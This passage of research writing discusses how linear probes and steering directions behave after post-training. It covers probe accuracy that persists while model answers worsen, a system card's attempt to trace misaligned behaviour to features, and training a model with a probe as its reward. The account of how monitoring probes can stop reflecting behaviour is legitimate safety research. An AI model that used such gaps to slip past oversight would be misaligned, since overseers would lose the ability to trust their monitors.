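A probe can keep its AUROC while the network changes how it uses the information, so an evaluation probe that stays accurate doesn't show that the model's behaviour has stayed the same. In Laubrock's experiments, the probes on the text's tokens changed little after post-training, but the models' own answers about authorship became less accurate, and d′ fell by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). When statements contained a negation, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training improved their answers.

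The effect of an edit may also change with training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an attempt to trace changes in misaligned behaviour to individual features. The features' causal effects "often changed over the course of post-training", which made it hard to explain a change in behaviour by a feature becoming more or less active. The features came from sparse autoencoders and the tests used steering, so this isn't direct evidence about linear probes, and the card gives no figure for how often the effects changed. The finding still suggests that developers should retest a steering direction on each new version of a model, even if the matching probe still classifies well.

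Yeung and Ramaswamy report a similar change for a probe direction. Before they used the probe as a reward in training, steering along its direction affected accuracy no more than steering along a random one. After training, at one of three steering strengths, accuracy was 8.3 points higher with the probe direction than with a random direction. They conclude that training had given the direction a causal role. The evidence is thin, because the test used only about 100 puzzles and steering along the probe direction raised accuracy by just 1.6 points over no steering. Most of the 8.3-point gap arose because the random direction lowered accuracy.
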